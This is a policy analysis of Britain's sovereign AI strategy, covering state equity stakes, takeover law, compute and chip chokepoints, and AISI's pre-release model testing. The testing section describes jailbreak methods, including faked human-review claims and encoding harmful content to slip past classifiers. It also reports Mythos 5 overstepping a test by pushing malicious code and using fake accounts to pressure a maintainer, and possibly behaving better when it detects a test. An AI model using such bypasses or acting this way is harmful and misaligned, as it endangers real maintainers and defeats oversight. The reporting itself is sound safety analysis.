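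Grants and free compute can also carry conditions. These are easier to enforce than a minority shareholder's wishes, because a company that breaks them can lose the rest of its grant or its compute time. The fund would have some room to set conditions, since it received more than 200 applications, for over 67 million GPU hours, in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

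The fund holds shares on market terms and some rights of first refusal. Its published offer reserves no board seat, veto or golden share. The shareholder agreements are private, so the fund may have the same protections as other small investors in each round. A golden share would be harder to keep secret, because companies normally write such rights into their articles of association, which anyone can read at Companies House.

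The fund also attaches few conditions to its investments. It puts companies through due diligence and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law, but it has published no condition about safety or model behaviour. The New Contract says the government attached no conditions to the investments. That may overlook the duty to obey the law, though this duty would apply anyway.

In a June debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, a peer asked the government to rule out funding companies that train their models on copyrighted work without a licence, wherever the training happens. The minister answered that companies must comply with "applicable UK law", which largely does not cover training abroad.

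Ministers still talk about values. In its October announcement, HM Treasury described backing British firms to develop AI in the UK, "where we can make sure it is shaped by our values". That influence depends on where a company works, which gives the government the same powers it has over any business in the country, so it doesn't explain what the shares add. Narayan praised Agon as an example of defence AI "built in the right way" but cited no term that would require the company to meet that standard.

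### The arithmetic of a minority stake

If the government had put the fund's entire original £500 million into Anthropic, it would have invested $650 million at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round valued the company at $380 billion. It later raised another $65 billion in a single round, an amount that Anglofuturism's *James Wise this is how Britain wins* says no British institution could match. Even if investors had still valued the existing business at $380 billion, the new cash would have brought the valuation to $445 billion.

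An investment of $650 million would buy about 0.15 per cent of a company valued at $445 billion, or 0.065 per cent at a valuation of $1 trillion.

A holder of 0.15 per cent can collect any dividends, sell the shares, and vote if they carry votes, and might have a limited right to inspect company records. Anthropic is an American company, so the British thresholds don't apply to it, but they give a sense of scale. A 5 per cent holding would cost about £17 billion, and a blocking stake of 25 per cent about £86 billion.

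Even a large investment may come without votes or a board seat. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to court documents obtained by the New York Times. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft helped to bring him back within days, but largely by offering jobs to him and his staff, which a British fund could not do.

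The state can afford significant influence only in companies that are still small. The fund's maximum of £10 million would buy at most 0.2 per cent of Fractile at its November valuation, but nearly 3 per cent of Agon. It would buy 20 per cent of a start-up worth £50 million, which is probably enough to negotiate for a board seat. The state would have to secure its influence in writing when it first invests, because later funding rounds will dilute its votes.

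### DeepMind's promises

One British company has already reached the frontier of AI under foreign ownership. Google bought DeepMind, a London lab with almost no revenue, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics and safety board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine 1843 that the parties had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

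Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders had negotiated for safety before most governments were thinking about it, but the public had no way to enforce the commitments they secured.

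A national stake like those the fund buys today would probably have changed very little. Most start-ups have a "drag-along" clause, which requires small shareholders to sell when the majority accepts an offer. If the state had owned 5 per cent of DeepMind, it would have received about £20 million and ceased to be a shareholder.

A golden share with a veto over the sale could have done more. Ministers might have used it to make Google publish the ethics board's membership or give the British government the right to enforce the military ban in court. But Google could have walked away, and DeepMind needed money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, nearly as much as the sovereign AI unit's entire original fund, and Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. With a British golden share, an independent DeepMind might have kept its promises but fallen behind for lack of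 money.

### Powers over takeovers

Ministers can now intervene in such a sale even if the government owns no shares. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company that works in certain sensitive sectors. A deal completed without the required approval is void.

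AI is one of the sectors, but the original regulations cover only AI used for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Ministers can themselves call in deals involving other companies, or smaller stakes that bring material influence over a company's policy, in some cases up to five years after the deal closes. After a review, they can clear, block or unwind the deal, or impose conditions. In 2022, for example, they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab.

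In 2014 the government had only the older merger rules in the Enterprise Act 2002. These depended largely on turnover and market share, so they would have been difficult to use to review the sale of a lab with hardly any revenue. Today, ministers would clearly have the power to review a sale like DeepMind's.

The Act still gives ministers limited influence over AI. It applies only when somebody gains control or influence over a company or asset, and ministers can impose only conditions proportionate to a national security risk. They could plausibly require a buyer to keep research in Britain, or to let AISI test models that are good at hacking, but a condition about how a model discusses assisted dying would be very hard to justify. The Act also gives them no power over a British company that abandons its safety promises without changing hands.

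### The case for the fund, and the objections

The fund's supporters have a better case on economics than on influence. In a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said that equity would give Britain "a stake in the technologies shaping our future" and protect people from economic shocks. The returns would come as they usually do in venture capital, where most investments fail and a few make enough to cover the losses. If the fund pays £10 million for 5 per cent of a company, later funding rounds halve its share, and the company reaches a value of £20 billion, the holding is worth £500 million, enough to repay the whole original fund. But the state would then have only 2.5 per cent of the votes, and so less influence over the company than when it invested.

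Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* links the policy to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments take many of the early risks behind successful technologies. On that view, it is fair for taxpayers to share the gains. This seems a sound argument for sharing the gains, and it would justify the fund even if the fund never influenced a model.

A second argument is that support keeps people and companies in Britain. Several founders made this argument when the government announced their awards, but that is weak evidence, since they were praising a government that had just helped them. Keeping companies is harder once they are ready to grow. A peer told the Lords in June that British companies tend to go to foreign funders and platforms at that stage, and the minister cited public compute, government purchasing and sites for data centres in reply. A stake of up to £10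 million can't do much to stop a company from leaving when its next round is worth hundreds of millions.

The fund responds that its backing attracts private money. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) cites another public programme, run by Innovate UK, in which £100 million of grants led to more than £1.25 billion of private investment. But that programme works with investors who choose promising companies, so much of the money might have come without the grants. The same doubt applies to the fund's larger deals. Ineffable's $1.1 billion round, for example, is unlikely to have depended on a few million pounds from the state.

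The state also learns from investing. Officials who read hundreds of applications find out what British labs are trying to build, what they lack and which are thinking of leaving. This knowledge could be one of the more useful things the fund contributes to AI policy, if it reaches the people who write the rules and test the models.

Critics mostly object that the fund's £500 million is too little. Wise partly agrees, according to Anglofuturism, but he thinks the deeper problem is that British pension funds have moved out of shares, which leaves the country's best companies to raise money in America. No government fund of this size could fix that. Tech.eu reported that some venture capitalists worried the fund would be slow and bureaucratic, but it made at least eight investments in just over seven months, which suggests otherwise.

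The fund also risks spreading its money too thinly, since £500 million would cover fifty companies at £10 million each. The fund replies that it concentrates on areas where Britain is already strong, a policy it calls a "sovereign edge". That is a sensible way to seek profits, and venture funds normally hold many companies, but spreading the money this widely is a poor way to gain influence. The same £500 million would buy roughly a tenth of Fractile, and an investor with that stake could expect a board seat.

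A more serious objection is that a government that profits from AI companies may regulate them less. The financial motive is small, because even a very successful fund would add little to public finances. The political motive is probably stronger, because ministers have called the fund their "bet on Britain" and posed with named companies, and a strict rule that ruined one of them would embarrass the government. The fund also offers to help founders identify regulatory barriers and find faster, safe routes to market. One part of government therefore has a reason to argue for companies that another part may need to restrain.

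Some signs are reassuring. AISI and the fund have been in separate departments since July, and AISI received an additional £120 million in October. The fund also wants to invest in companies that test and monitor AI, and those companies would gain from stricter rules. But separate departments make Clifford's bargain harder to strike.

Wise's position raises a narrower conflict. He chairs the fund while remaining a partner at Balderton, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, according to London Tech Week's profile *James Wise*. Balderton could own shares in a company that wants the fund's money, or in that company's competitor. The government can reply that the fund needs an experienced investor, and that the managing partner, not Wise, chairs the committee that approves deals. The managing partner must also stay out of any decision that affects their own interests. In May, a parliamentarian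 asked what part the chair would play in approving investments. Narayan's answer, published by Parallel Parliament, described the boards and the committee but did not mention the chair.

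## Compute, chips and bargaining power

A government may want chips and data centres to train and run AI models at home, or it may want to hold a part of the supply chain that other countries need, so that it can bargain with them. Ministers call both aims sovereignty, but they require different policies. A supercomputer full of American chips gives British researchers computing time but almost no bargaining power. Britain might gain bargaining power if a British company made a vital part for Nvidia, the American firm that dominates AI chips, though this wouldn't in itself give researchers more computing time.

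### Britain's public supercomputers

The fund's free supercomputer time comes from the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines for researchers, start-ups and public services. The best known is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with £225 million of government money, according to TechInformed. *Isambard-AI*, a paper by the machine's designers, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, reports that it has 5,448 Nvidia chips and a peak speed of over 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion operations a second. Two smaller machines, Dawn and Zenith, are in Cambridge.

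Clifford's plan recommended expanding this resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and ministers agreed. Much of the money for that is in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which came out on 8 June and promises over £1.1 billion. The published parts add up to about £1.12 billion:

- £750 million for an AI supercomputer, due in 2030, of which £400 million is for specialised chips
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor
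- £120 million to help companies design and test new chips
- £80 million for skills, of which £45 million is new
- £18 million for research on hardware security

Of the £400 million for chips, £150 million is an advance market commitment. Before the chips are sold commercially, the government publishes a specification and promises to buy chips that meet it. A start-up can then show investors that it has a customer. The commitment covers inference chips, which run trained models.

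Press coverage of the plan is easy to misread. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) places the plan's £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Edinburgh is getting a supercomputer at the same price, but it is mainly for scientific simulation, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) counts it separately from the plan's £1.1 billion. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* almost certainly describes the Hardware Plan under another name, since it gives the same total and the same £750 million supercomputer. It presents the plan as a response to the MPs' warning about unreliable allies, but the plan came out a month before that warning.

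At Isambard-AI's price per unit of computing, £750 million would buy a machine a little over three times as large. Most of the twentyfold expansion therefore has to come from cheaper computing and from other machines. That is plausible by 2030 because chips are getting faster for the same money, but everyone else will benefit from those improvements too.

### What the public machines could train

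Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A start-up with the fund's maximum award has 1 million GPU hours. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the award is worth

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, running all year, supply about 48 million GPU hours, or 6.9 × 10^25 operations on the same assumptions. The machine's advertised speed per chip is nearly four times higher because it counts 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise. A developer who trained mostly in 8-bit numbers might get twice as many operations from the machine as calculated here.

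Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing power, lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known. An older Epoch AI list includes an estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

| Compute | Operations | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million GPU hours | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.3 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 per cent |
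| Isambard-AI for a year | 6.9 × 10^25 | 14 per cent |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 100 per cent |

The fund's largest award is equivalent to about a week of Isambard-AI's full capacity. This is somewhat more computing than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V2 model in 2024, so it is a substantial amount for a specialist model. Training Grok 4 took about 350 times as much, and Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to repeat that run.

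Grok 4 may be a misleading yardstick, though. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, highlighted a new disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Isambard-AI could supply 10^26 operations in about seventeen months. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos 5, to have used more. Even so, a mid-sized public machine is closer to some frontier training runs than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

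To train its own Claude in Bristol, Britain would need more than the compute for the final run. Developers also spend compute on experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and they need staff who know how to do all this. The project behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 300 times what Isambard-AI has. A British team would also need Isambard-AI to itself, but the start-ups that applied to Sovereign AI in its first three months already wanted about 40 per cent more GPU hours than the machine can supply in a year.

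The gap may also widen. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would make the largest training runs some 600 times bigger, while Britain's target is a twentyfold increase. But the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, released in July 2025, so either growth has slowed or developers have stopped publishing enough to estimate it.

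The better case for public compute is that Britain can use it for work that doesn't require the largest training runs. Researchers can adapt open-weight models and examine how they work, and public services can keep a stored model running if a foreign supplier withdraws. These uses give Britain access and some control at home, but they don't give foreign developers a reason to change their own models.

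### Who controls a data centre in Britain

A data centre in Britain is subject to British planning rules and courts, but foreign companies and governments can still control much of what happens inside it through its owner, its chips, its software and American export rules.

Ownership matters most for commercial cloud services. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's cloud infrastructure revenue, according to *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). Both companies must obey American directives of the kind Anthropic received in June. British customers have little bargaining power over either company, because fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year and Britain accounts for only about 3 per cent of global demand. UKCloud, a British-owned provider, has already collapsed. *Technological Chokepoints*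 recommends "managed dependence", which means making it easier to move data and protecting the most sensitive uses, without trying to build a British rival.

New investment is mostly adding to this dependence. RCR Wireless reports that AMD, an American chip company, and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, have together committed £3.75 billion to British AI. That is more than three times the value of the Hardware Plan.

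Isambard-AI is domestically owned but relies on foreign chips. Its processor cores use designs from Arm, a Cambridge company, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI is 11th fastest supercomputer in the world*, but Nvidia supplied the GPUs, which do most of the AI work. A ban on chip exports would hurt much more slowly than the June ban on models did, because installed chips keep working. The operators would first run short of spare parts, and after a few years the machine would be out of date. Owning hardware therefore gives a government time to negotiate.

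Software also ties the buyer to the chipmaker, though less visibly. Programmers write most AI code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's own programming platform, and only Nvidia can supply many of the updates. Moving to another make of chip means rewriting and retesting code. The supercomputer planned for 2030 will mix several kinds of chip, so users will have to write software that works on more than one, which could be one of the project's more useful effects.

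The US claims authority over many advanced chips wherever they go, including chips made in Taiwan with American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world but exempted Britain and a few other allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Britain kept its access throughout, but it had no vote in either decision.

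Another American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting chips overseas that they could not import. The rule is not aimed at British users, but a British data centre with a large Chinese customer could presumably need American permission to serve it. Export control has therefore moved from who may buy a chip to who may use it, which a data centre's owner would normally expect to settle with its own government.

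### How a chokepoint gives leverage

A chokepoint is a part of a supply chain that others need and cannot quickly replace. The country that has one can threaten to withhold the part unless it gets something in return. Four conditions have to hold for the threat to work:

- Other countries cannot do without the part.
- They have few substitutes, and developing one would take years.
- They believe that the government would really cut them off.
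- The government can tolerate the cost, including its own company's lost sales and any retaliation.

Sim and colleagues offer a similar framework for assessing how dependent a country is on a technology (exposure), how much damage losing it would do (strategic importance), and whether the government can realistically do anything about it (feasibility). They designed it mainly to find a country's weaknesses, but a government can also use it to find where other countries depend on its own. Their example of such dependence is the Dutch company ASML.

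ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as exists on the first two conditions. It makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of advanced chips onto silicon, and nobody can make leading AI chips in volume without them. It sells only about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, at $220 million or more each. Its old Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology, and a newcomer would need years to reproduce the lasers, optics and know-how.

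It does much worse on the other two. ASML has only a few customers at the frontier and depends on working closely with them to improve its machines. Sim and colleagues think that cutting off one of its main markets could destroy the company, so other governments have good reason to doubt the Dutch would do it. Each threat also encourages the customer to develop a replacement, as China is trying to do. The Netherlands relies on the US for its defence and on a financial system that the US largely controls, so it would have far more to lose than the US in a dispute between them. ASML is also a private company, and the Dutch government cannot order it to serve foreign policy without discouraging people from building similar companies.

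Dutch control over lithography exports has certainly had effects on the world, but a good part of the leverage has so far been American. ASML has been unable to ship its most advanced machines to China because the Dutch government let an export licence lapse in 2019, after American officials lobbied against the sale. The paper describes Dutch decisions on these exports as closely coordinated with US policy and at times shaped by it.

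The paper recommends using a chokepoint as a deterrent and holding it within a coalition of allies. Deterrence requires less of the other country than a demand does. The Dutch could plausibly deter another country from cutting them off, because they would only have to retaliate if it did. To get that country to change its AI policy, they would have to make a threat that they might need to carry out unprovoked.

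### Britain's candidates

Ministers want Britain to be an "indispensable partner" in some areas of AI hardware and to have "strategic leverage" where it matters most. The Hardware Plan names several British strengths, which are assessed below against the same conditions.

| Technology | Do others need it? | Can they replace it? | Could Britain withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs (Arm) | Yes, widely | Partly, over several years | Through export licences, at high cost |
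| Inference chips (Fractile, OLIX) | Not yet | Yes, with American chips | Yes, but few would notice |
| Photonics (Oriole, Lumai) | Not yet | Yes, at present | Yes, but with little effect so far |
| Secure processors (CHERI) | Not yet | Yes, with less secure processors | No, the design is public |

Arm is the only serious candidate today. Its designs are in almost every smartphone and in many of the processors that work beside AI chips. A company could switch from Arm to Intel's or AMD's processors, or to the open standard RISC-V, but rewriting its software would take a long time. Arm therefore meets the first condition well and the second in part.

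The British government doesn't control Arm. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns about 90 per cent of it, and Arm's shares trade in New York. Britain can, however, restrict Arm's exports through licensing. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had not sold its most powerful designs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, because it expected Britain and the US to refuse a licence. But the US also wanted that restriction. A British threat to cut off Nvidia or Apple would damage Arm first, and the US could retaliate by restricting chips, cloud services or models, all of which Britain needs more than America needs Arm. Such a threat would also be hard to reconcile with the Hardware Plan, which promises to design export licences around companies' needs.

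Inference chips and photonics, which uses light to move data or do calculations, are too new to judge. Oriole, for example, is testing its optical networks with AMD and expects a wider rollout in 2027. Sim and colleagues recommend "pre-emptive shaping" for important technologies whose markets are still open, which means helping domestic companies before buyers settle on a competitor. They apply it to quantum computing in the EU, but the same reasoning supports British spending on photonics. The companies the fund has backed are also at this early stage. If one of them became indispensable, it would still depend on foreign factories, because Britain cannot manufacture leading-edge chips. The government of the country where its chips were made could then weaken Britain's bargaining power by restricting production.

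CHERI, by contrast, might make AI safer without Britain threatening anyone. It is a way of building processors so that programs cannot misuse memory, which removes whole classes of security flaws. Cambridge researchers developed it with SRI International, an American institute, and published the design. Britain therefore can't gain leverage by withholding it, but chipmakers elsewhere are free to use it. If they adopted it widely, British research would influence how securely AI systems run in other countries.

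### From securing supply to changing a model

The best-documented uses of hardware leverage concern access to hardware. Dutch and American controls determine which countries can buy chipmaking machines and chips, and they have had a large effect. Epoch AI found in September that export controls constrain Huawei's most important ways of expanding its AI computing. A November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These controls limit how much AI China can train and run, but they do not set rules for how a Chinese developer's model should answer questions.

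Access to hardware has also led companies to change their behaviour. In 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal that brought it investment from Microsoft and access to American technology. This was a substantial concession, but it concerned suppliers and security. The case closest to a change in a model's behaviour is the stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June before Washington lifted its restrictions. The US secured that change by controlling the export of the model itself, which it could do because Anthropic is an American company. A country that only made a component would not have had that power.

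Supplying a component is hard to turn into influence over a model's behaviour, partly because so many companies stand between the two. Suppose the Dutch government wanted ChatGPT to answer questions about euthanasia differently. ASML sells machines to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to OpenAI. The Dutch would have to threaten TSMC, which has no say in ChatGPT's answers, and hope the pressure passed through Nvidia and the cloud companies to OpenAI. The threat would be so far out of proportion to the demand that it would not be credible. This kind of leverage suits large, simple demands, such as "keep selling to us". Demands about a model's values are usually small and detailed, and a developer can appear to comply without changing much.

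A coalition could credibly demand more than a single country could, and the think tank IPPR has proposed that middle powers pool their capabilities. Members would still have to agree on what to ask for, and they could probably agree on continued access more easily than on how a model should discuss euthanasia.

British officials describe a gentler way to gain influence. Oliver Ilott, then a senior official at DSIT, argued in June that investments like the Hardware Plan would earn Britain a seat at the global table, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. This may well be true of meetings about chips, where a country with good designers and a large public order is worth inviting. But Ilott also wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. That is a reasonable economic policy, but it gives up the threat to keep a model out, which is one of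 the few threats Britain could make.

A start-up might accept conditions in return for free public compute, but the leading developers have little reason to. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 alone to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July, about 200 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Anthropic is one of several companies that use Colossus 2.

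## Testing models before release

AISI can influence how safe a model is, even though it owns no shares in any AI company and controls nothing a company needs to build a model. It has this influence because the leading developers let it examine their models before release and sometimes fix the problems it finds, though no law requires them to do either.

### How a test can change a model

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer makes it available. A thorough test has four steps:

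1. The developer gives the testers a remote connection to the model. It may add a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, and an explanation of its safeguards.
2. The testers use the helpful-only version to measure what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed. They then try to break the safeguards on the normal version.
3. They report faults privately, in enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce them.
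4. The developer decides whether to repair the safeguards, delay the release or accept the risk. If there is time, the testers try again.

A state can be good at testing models before release without having a leading AI company. Some of the necessary knowledge is secret, such as whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, and governments employ people who have it. The developer gets free expert testing and can tell customers that a public body has examined its model.

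### AISI's origins and methods

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to Downing Street. According to a TIME article reposted by Magzter, he surprised them by asking about the risks of AI and invited them to a summit to be held that November. In June he announced that the three companies would give the government early access to their models. A Frontier AI Taskforce began the work and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called it the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. Britain had therefore secured its access well over a year before Clifford proposed a Sovereign AI Unit.

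The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to its own list of milestones. Later that year, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. When ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, they said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Of Clifford's three objects of influence, AISI works mainly on safety and very little on values, though it does study whether models can manipulate people.

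The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers and distributes over £15 million in research grants. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the Budget committed another £500 million to frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. It does not give a breakdown, but the extra £120 million that AISI received in October is presumably part of the £500 million.

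AISI's methods depend on the risk. It measures hacking ability by having a model attack a simulated company network and recording how far it gets. It tests safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. It tests alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its operators intend, by putting the model in a realistic situation where it could overstep its instructions and seeing whether it does. AISI has also published Inspect, the software it uses to run many of these tests, so other laboratories can repeat them.

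### Findings that changed safeguards

The two best-documented cases date from 2025, and in both the developer described what it changed.

In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user, and then in GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its monitor, an AI system that checks conversations for dangerous content. The testers found seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent, according to its system card, the safety document published with it. In September OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which had led to engineering fixes, changes in policy enforcement and further training of the monitor.

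GPT-5's release also shows the limits of this influence. AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI said in its system card at launch that it was still patching it. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and lost their account. That may be right, but it was OpenAI's decision to release the model before finishing the patch.

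Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave AISI and the American institute early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which screen both users' requests and Claude's answers. The testers found they could fool the classifiers with false claims that a human had already reviewed a request. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic wrote that it had fixed the first fault, and that the second had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. This is a larger change than any OpenAI described, though Anthropic gave no figures for how much it helped and credited the two institutes together.

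Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, and both employ other testers who might have found the same faults. Still, the companies described specific weaknesses and repairs, which is much better evidence of influence than a general statement that a partnership was valuable. Neither company described postponing a release.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is consistent with these accounts. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and AISI's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

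### Findings that measured risk

Much of AISI's work informs people about how dangerous a model is without leading to any documented change in the model. This includes its largest public investigation of 2026, which began with a failure in AISI's own tests.

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in about one test in five.

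To find out why, AISI's researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it again and questioned the model about what the task allowed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

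AISI says it repaired its own test environment by improving how it isolates and monitors models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, which ran a separate analysis, both found that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models can tell that they are in a test. The answer affects how AISI's influence should be judged. If a developer changes a model after a critical report and the model then behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, the next results will make the report look much more effective than it was.

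AISI's measurements also go to ministers, and the institute influences the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter at the end of November, its directors told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had already telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis.

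Its effect on the companies is harder to establish. On 30 November, two days after his call with Burnham, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The timing is not enough to credit AISI or Burnham with the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said it was not a response to any specific incident. Training had been due to start in November, so the company had probably made its decision before the call.

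### What the memoranda promise

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers. These record what the parties intend to do together, and neither party can usually enforce them in court.

| Company | Date | What the company offers | What Britain offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Help with using AI in public services and science, and research with AISI | Officials to work with, and public services in which to try Claude |
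| OpenAI | July 2025 | Technical information for AISI, and possible investment in data centres | Help in finding public uses for its models and sites for data centres |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Models, data and ideas for joint safety research | The time and expertise of AISI's researchers |

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, not legally binding, and mostly about adoption and growth. Anthropic's was the first of its kind and is not exclusive, according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025). OpenAI's comes closest to Clifford's hopes for influence over values, since it mentions safeguards that uphold democratic values, but it doesn't define those values or specify who would check that they are upheld. Google DeepMind's memorandum is with AISI itself and covers narrower research questions, such as how to monitor a model's reasoning.

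DSIT described the Anthropic agreement as the work of the new Sovereign AI Unit, and according to the OECD the unit also had a part in OpenAI's. The unit therefore helped negotiate with two frontier developers in which it holds no shares. But it did not bring about the testing, since AISI had examined models from both companies in 2024, before either signed. The memoranda added an official commitment to continue, which is useful when staff or ministers change. That commitment did not stop Anthropic from withholding a model from AISI in September 2026, nineteen months after signing, and doing so broke no contract.

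### The dispute of autumn 2026

American officials had been building up their own testing. In May 2026 they announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said they had updated their 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI still took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in July that it was unclear whether, or on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced systems.

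In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

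Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and added: "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to the administration's worries about increasingly capable models after a series of incidents.

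Anthropic appears to have complied. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad, as quickly as possible. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before Politico's report, so either the White House made its request well before the request became public, or Anthropic anticipated it.

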